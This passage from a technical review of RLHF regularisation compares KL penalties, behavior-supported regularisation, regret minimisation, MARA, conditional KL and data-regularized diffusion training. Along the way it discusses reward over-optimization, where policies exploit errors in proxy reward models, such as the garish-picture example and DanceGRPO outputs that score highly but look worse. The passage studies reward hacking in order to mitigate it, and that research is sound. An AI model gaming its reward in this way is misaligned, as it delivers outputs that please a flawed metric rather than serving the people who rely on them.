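Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that distance from the base model is the wrong thing to limit, however it is measured. A KL penalty, they say, restricts moves towards answers that the reward model scores reliably as much as moves towards answers that it does not. They train a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and call an answer unsupported if it contains a token that this model rules out. Their proxy reward model agreed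 with a stronger one on 76% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58% of those involving unsupported ones. Their method, BSPO, gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

This targets the errors more directly, but a proxy that misjudges a quarter of supported comparisons still leaves the model many errors to exploit. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the gold reward peaked at 0.96 under BSPO and 1.27 under plain GRPO.

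Wang and colleagues make a related objection. They accept that staying near the base model can be useful, but say that it also suppresses improvements and doesn't settle what the model should optimise. Their method changes the reward instead. For each prompt, it minimises the policy's worst-case regret over all reward functions within a total distance δ of the proxy. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy for a given reward function. In practice, this adds a bonus to answers with a high proxy reward but a low probability, which keeps the model from concentrating on a single answer. Minimising regret reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 0.79 for the more usual approach of maximising the worst-case reward.

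The exact solution spreads probability over the answers with the highest proxy rewards and always gives the top-scoring answer the largest share, so it depends on the proxy ranking answers correctly. Wang and colleagues assume this when they prove that their method beats the worst-case approach. In the tennis example, the proxy ranks the garish picture first. With δ = 10, the solution gives that picture a probability of 50%, and true quality is 0.8. No value of δ raises true quality above 1, which is below the base model's 1.28.

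In this example, only the base model's probabilities indicate that the garish picture is unusual, and the solution ignores them. Training starts from the base model and moves away from it gradually, so the method keeps some of that information for a while.

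## Why can outputs lose variety under a KL penalty, and does the direction of the KL matter?

A generator can lose variety even when its reward has no errors. Faults in training can cause this, but the exact solution of the penalised problem can also have little variety. The tilted distribution from the first section multiplies the base odds of output x over output y by exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

If two outputs have the same reward, this factor is 1, so odds of 9 to 1 under the base model stay at 9 to 1 for every β. If the outputs are equally likely under the base model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favor of the higher-reward output are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, at β = 0.01 and about 10^43 to 1 at β = 0.001.

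A KL penalty keeps a positive probability on every output that the base model can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it therefore prevents collapse. But that probability can be very small. At 1 in 22,000, the second output would almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

### Collapse at the optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from these odds in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They count a distribution as diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability, and they show that common settings rule this out. A small β puts nearly all the probability on the best outputs when rewards vary, and if rewards are equal, no β can raise the probability of a rare good output relative to a common one.

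If the rarer output has the higher reward, the two outputs are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of their base odds. With base odds of 9 to 1 and a reward gap of 0.1, this happens at β = 0.1/log 9 = 0.046. At β = 0.02 the rarer output is 16 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about 2,400 times as likely. Only a narrow range of β keeps both outputs common, and an engineer who does not know the base odds cannot tell where that range is.

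When good outputs have equal rewards, the tilt leaves the base model's variety among them unchanged. Whether that counts as collapse depends on whether one wants the base model's mix of good outputs or an even mix.

### Raising the reward of rare good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues want an even mix, and they get it by changing the reward. Their method, MARA, finds the outputs in each batch that score above a threshold and picks the one that is most likely under the base model, z. Every other good output y then gets the reward

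r(z) + β log( p_base(z) / p_base(y) )

Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives every good output the same probability. The change in reward can be small. For the two answers with base odds of 9 to 1, a bonus of only 0.022 for the rarer one makes them equally likely at β = 0.01.

The remedy depends on the reward being accurate for rare outputs. In the tennis example at β = 1, with a threshold of 2, MARA would raise the garish picture's share from 12% to 35% and lower average true quality from 1.35 to 1.00, below the base model's 1.28.

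In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty at β between 0.001 and 0.03, all runs but one ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often.

The collapse in the ordinary runs goes further than the theory predicts. The optimal model keeps the base model's odds, so it would still give both answers unless the base model almost never gave one of them. Training noise is a likely cause. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, all with the same reward. The average update is zero, but each update moves the model a little at random. Suppose one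 update moves the probability of answering 1 from 50% to either 40% or 60%. The average is still 50%, but the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that the expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function along the possible updates.

A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this drift. Dropping an answer that makes up 10% of the correct ones adds only 0.105 nats of reverse KL. At β = 0.001, this adds a penalty of about 0.0001, compared with a reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

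GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward and scored the results with a second reward model. They built MARA on RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. "Distinct answers" counts how many substantially different kinds of answer the model gives to the same request.

| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
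|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a convincing gain over RLOO. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had removed. In a third experiment, on drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, but its molecules did not cover a wider range of chemical structures.

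*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing the reward by the output's current probability. Without a KL term, each output's probability at the optimum is then proportional to its reward, so two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.9 have odds of 10 to 9. With this change, the KL penalty can keep the model near its reference without also having to prevent collapse.

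### Swapping the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's samples. The forward KL averages over the base model's samples and penalizes the loss of an output much more heavily. Suppose the base model produces some output 10% of the time and the tuned model produces it 0.01% of the time, while all other outputs keep their relative probabilities. The reverse KL is 0.10 nats and the forward KL is 0.60 nats. If the output disappears, the reverse KL barely changes, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

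For this reason, textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these labels describe how a simple distribution, such as a single Gaussian, fits a complicated target. A flexible enough model can match the target by minimising either divergence. But in a penalised objective, the choice of divergence also changes the target.

To find the target for a forward-KL penalty, maximise E_p[r] − β KL(p_base ‖ p). Raising any output's probability slightly must be worth the same amount, Λ, at the optimum, so r(x) + β p_base(x)/p(x) = Λ. Rearranging gives

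p(x) = β p_base(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their base odds here too. With a forward-KL penalty, 9 to 1 again stays at 9 to 1 for every β.

The two penalties differ when rewards differ. For two equally likely outputs with rewards 0.1 apart, the optimal odds are:

| Penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
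|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 22,000 to 1 | 10^43 to 1 |
| Forward KL | 20 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The direction of the KL matters a great deal when good outputs have slightly different scores. Both the forward-KL and reverse-KL optima concentrate as β shrinks, but the forward-KL optimum does so far more slowly. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the base probabilities rather than on the type of KL, and that is correct for equal rewards.

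Forward KL gives weaker protection against a faulty reward. In the tennis example, a forward-KL penalty at β = 2.3 gives the same average proxy reward as reverse KL at β = 1, about 1.8, but the garish picture's share is 17% instead of 12%, and true quality is 1.14 instead of 1.35. Forward KL also adds no penalty for outputs that the base model never produces, as long as the model keeps producing everything else. The first section's fourth picture has a base probability of zero and a proxy reward of 100. Its probability stays at zero under reverse KL for every positive β, but rises to 99% under forward KL at β = 1.

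### Is reverse KL to blame for falling pass@k?

Researchers often measure the variety of a reasoning model's outputs by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@k below the base model's when k is large. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the reverse KL is a primary cause of this drop, because it is mode-seeking and drives the model towards a single solution.

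Their alternative first has the base model answer every training question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right (at least six times out of eight for Llama) go into a separate set. On this set, the model trains only to keep the forward KL small, which amounts to supervised learning on the base model's own correct answers. On all other questions, it trains on the reward with no penalty. A second version replaces the forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

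The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark it trained on, Spider tests it on other databases, and the mathematics column is the average pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
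| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse and forward KL gave almost the same pass@16, and both did better than no penalty. Reverse KL did worse on unfamiliar tasks, where it was no better than no penalty on Spider and worse than no penalty in mathematics. These results are stronger evidence that forward KL prevents forgetting than that reverse KL removes variety on the training task.

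With rewards of 0 or 1, reaching the optimum of the reverse-KL objective cannot lower pass@k on the training questions. On any question that the base model sometimes gets right, the optimum raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so pass@k rises for every k. A fall must come from training that misses the optimum, or from side effects on questions outside the training set.

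Li and colleagues expect reverse KL to narrow the model and forward KL to keep it broad, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues expect either penalty to lead to a narrow target under common settings. The experiments above do not settle this disagreement, because the forward-KL method also changes which questions carry a penalty and trains only on correct answers. The choice of questions alone has a large effect. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon term to all the training questions, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%.

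The methods also draw their samples from different models. If tuning has lowered an answer's probability from 10% to 0.01%, the answer appears about once in 10,000 samples from the tuned model, so a penalty estimated from those samples does almost nothing to restore it. The same answer still makes up about a tenth of the stored base-model samples, so a penalty estimated from them includes it often.

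A fair test would apply both directions of the KL penalty to the same questions and stored answers, then compare the models at equal one-attempt accuracy. Researchers can estimate the reverse KL from stored answers by weighting each one by p/p_base. If the reverse-KL model kept its pass@k in this test, the earlier loss of variety would be due to the source of the samples rather than the direction of the KL, and if it did not, the direction would be responsible. On a small task, such as choosing between 1 and 2, researchers could also calculate each penalty's optimum and check whether training reached it.

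*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both KL directions within a single method, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model more random than mathematics problems require. This result fits both accounts, since a model can keep more variety and still score lower.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards suggests how training can miss the optimum. Without a penalty, any mixture of right answers earns the maximum reward of 1, even if it's a single answer repeated every time. With any positive penalty weight β, the only optimum is the tilted distribution. As β shrinks toward zero, this distribution approaches the base model restricted to right answers, which preserves their relative probabilities.

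The success rate μ at the optimum has a simple formula in terms of the base model's success rate A:

μ/(1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · A/(1 − A)

For a target success rate of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman recommends choosing the target μ and calculating β from it, because the same β corresponds to very different targets for strong and weak base models.

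But a real network may be unable to represent the base model restricted to right answers. Among the distributions it can represent, a small β favours the one that is right most often. One of Dymetman's examples has three right answers and two wrong ones. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and gives the right answers in the same proportions as the base model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. For any β below about 0.064, the second candidate has the higher penalised objective.

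A slightly larger example shows the collapse in training. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. The base model restricted to correct sequences gives about 49% to the other six. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

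The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" do apply here, because the model is too limited to match its target. Fitting the same model by forward KL to the base model's correct answers kept its outputs much more varied, but only 39% of them were correct, compared with 35% for the base model. In Dymetman's experiments, a model that could represent the target also collapsed at small β, because the steep early gains in correctness led training towards a single answer. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse. These examples have only 27 possible outputs, and Dymetman presents collapse in large models as a qualitative prediction.

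Huang, Yan and colleagues propose a penalty designed for right-or-wrong rewards. By the chain rule, the ordinary reverse KL splits into three parts:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = KL(success rates) + μ KL(right answers) + (1 − μ) KL(wrong answers)

The first part penalizes the model for succeeding more often. Raising the success rate from 20% to 90% adds 1.15 nats even if the mix of right answers stays the same. Conditional KL keeps only the divergence between the two models' distributions of right answers.

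To estimate it, the method computes the log-ratio, log(p/p_base), of each right answer in a group. It subtracts their average from each log-ratio and multiplies the result by β to get that answer's penalty. Two right answers with log-ratios of 3 and 1 therefore get penalties of β and −β, which pulls their relative odds back towards those of the base model without lowering their combined probability. Wrong answers get no penalty, and neither does the only right answer in a group.

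Huang, Yan and colleagues compared conditional KL with ordinary KL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. Conditional KL at a strength of 1 preserved the entropy of the right answers about as well as ordinary KL at 0.3, and gave higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. The model trained without a penalty did well on problems similar to its training set but collapsed on much harder ones.

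### Anchoring a diffusion model to data

Penalties based on the tuned model's own samples have a further weakness in diffusion models. The reverse KL of a denoising step depends on how much the tuned and base networks' predictions differ at a noisy image the tuned model has reached. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that training gradually moves these noisy images into regions where the base network saw little or no data. The base network's predictions there may be poor, so matching them doesn't show that an image is realistic. The sum over denoising steps is still the KL from the base sampler, but the base sampler is no longer a good model of real images in those regions.

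Ye and colleagues trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 using Flow-GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1). The measured KL levelled off around the middle of training, but videos generated later in training still developed unrealistic noise textures.

Their method, DDRL, computes the penalty on real or pre-generated examples instead. It starts with a clean example and adds noise to it. Because the clean example is known, the correct distribution for the slightly less noisy version is a Gaussian with a known mean. The model's own denoising step is also Gaussian, with a mean that depends on its prediction of the noise. The KL between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means (see the second section), and here that squared distance is proportional to ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖². This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. Its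 sum over all steps, with the right weights, equals the forward KL from noised data to the model's sampling paths, plus a constant.

Combining a forward KL with the plain reward would not give the tilted distribution, so DDRL's theory replaces the reward r with −exp(−(r − c)/β), where c = β log E_data[exp(r/β)]. At the optimum, the slope of the forward-KL term, p_data/p, must cancel this transformed reward, which gives p = p_data · exp((r − c)/β). This is the tilted distribution with the data in place of the base model. But the loss that Ye and colleagues train with uses standardised rewards without this transformation, so the theorem does not cover it.

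They compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO at β = 0.01 and with DanceGRPO, a similar method without a KL penalty. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model, trained on the VideoAlign reward for 128 updates. For the vote columns, fifteen researchers compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one. Each number in those columns is the percentage of comparisons the method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

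| Method | Text-to-video reward | Votes against DDRL | Image-to-video reward | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.177 | – |

DanceGRPO had the highest rewards, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. DanceGRPO's videos also followed their prompts less well than the base model's, which its average reward didn't show. The difference was clearer after 256 updates, when DDRL won 32% of its comparisons with the base model, lost 16% and tied the rest, while no Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO run won more than 8%.

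For images, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using the base model's own pictures as the data to remove any advantage from new data. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 with DDRL and to 0.85 with each of the other methods. Voters preferred DDRL's pictures to Flow-GRPO's by 22 percentage points and to DanceGRPO's by 53. The ImageReward score, which none of the methods were trained to raise, was 1.14 for DDRL, 1.13 for the base model, 1.03 for Flow-GRPO and 0.80 for DanceGRPO.

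The methods also differ in sampling steps and use of guidance, so the forward KL may not account for the whole advantage. Ye and colleagues cite the held-out scores as evidence that DDRL preserves diversity, but each score is computed from a single picture, so it doesn't measure variety across pictures. They also found that the diffusion loss gives a warning sign of reward hacking that takes little compute. When the loss rose by more than 10% during training, most of the model's outputs already exploited the reward.
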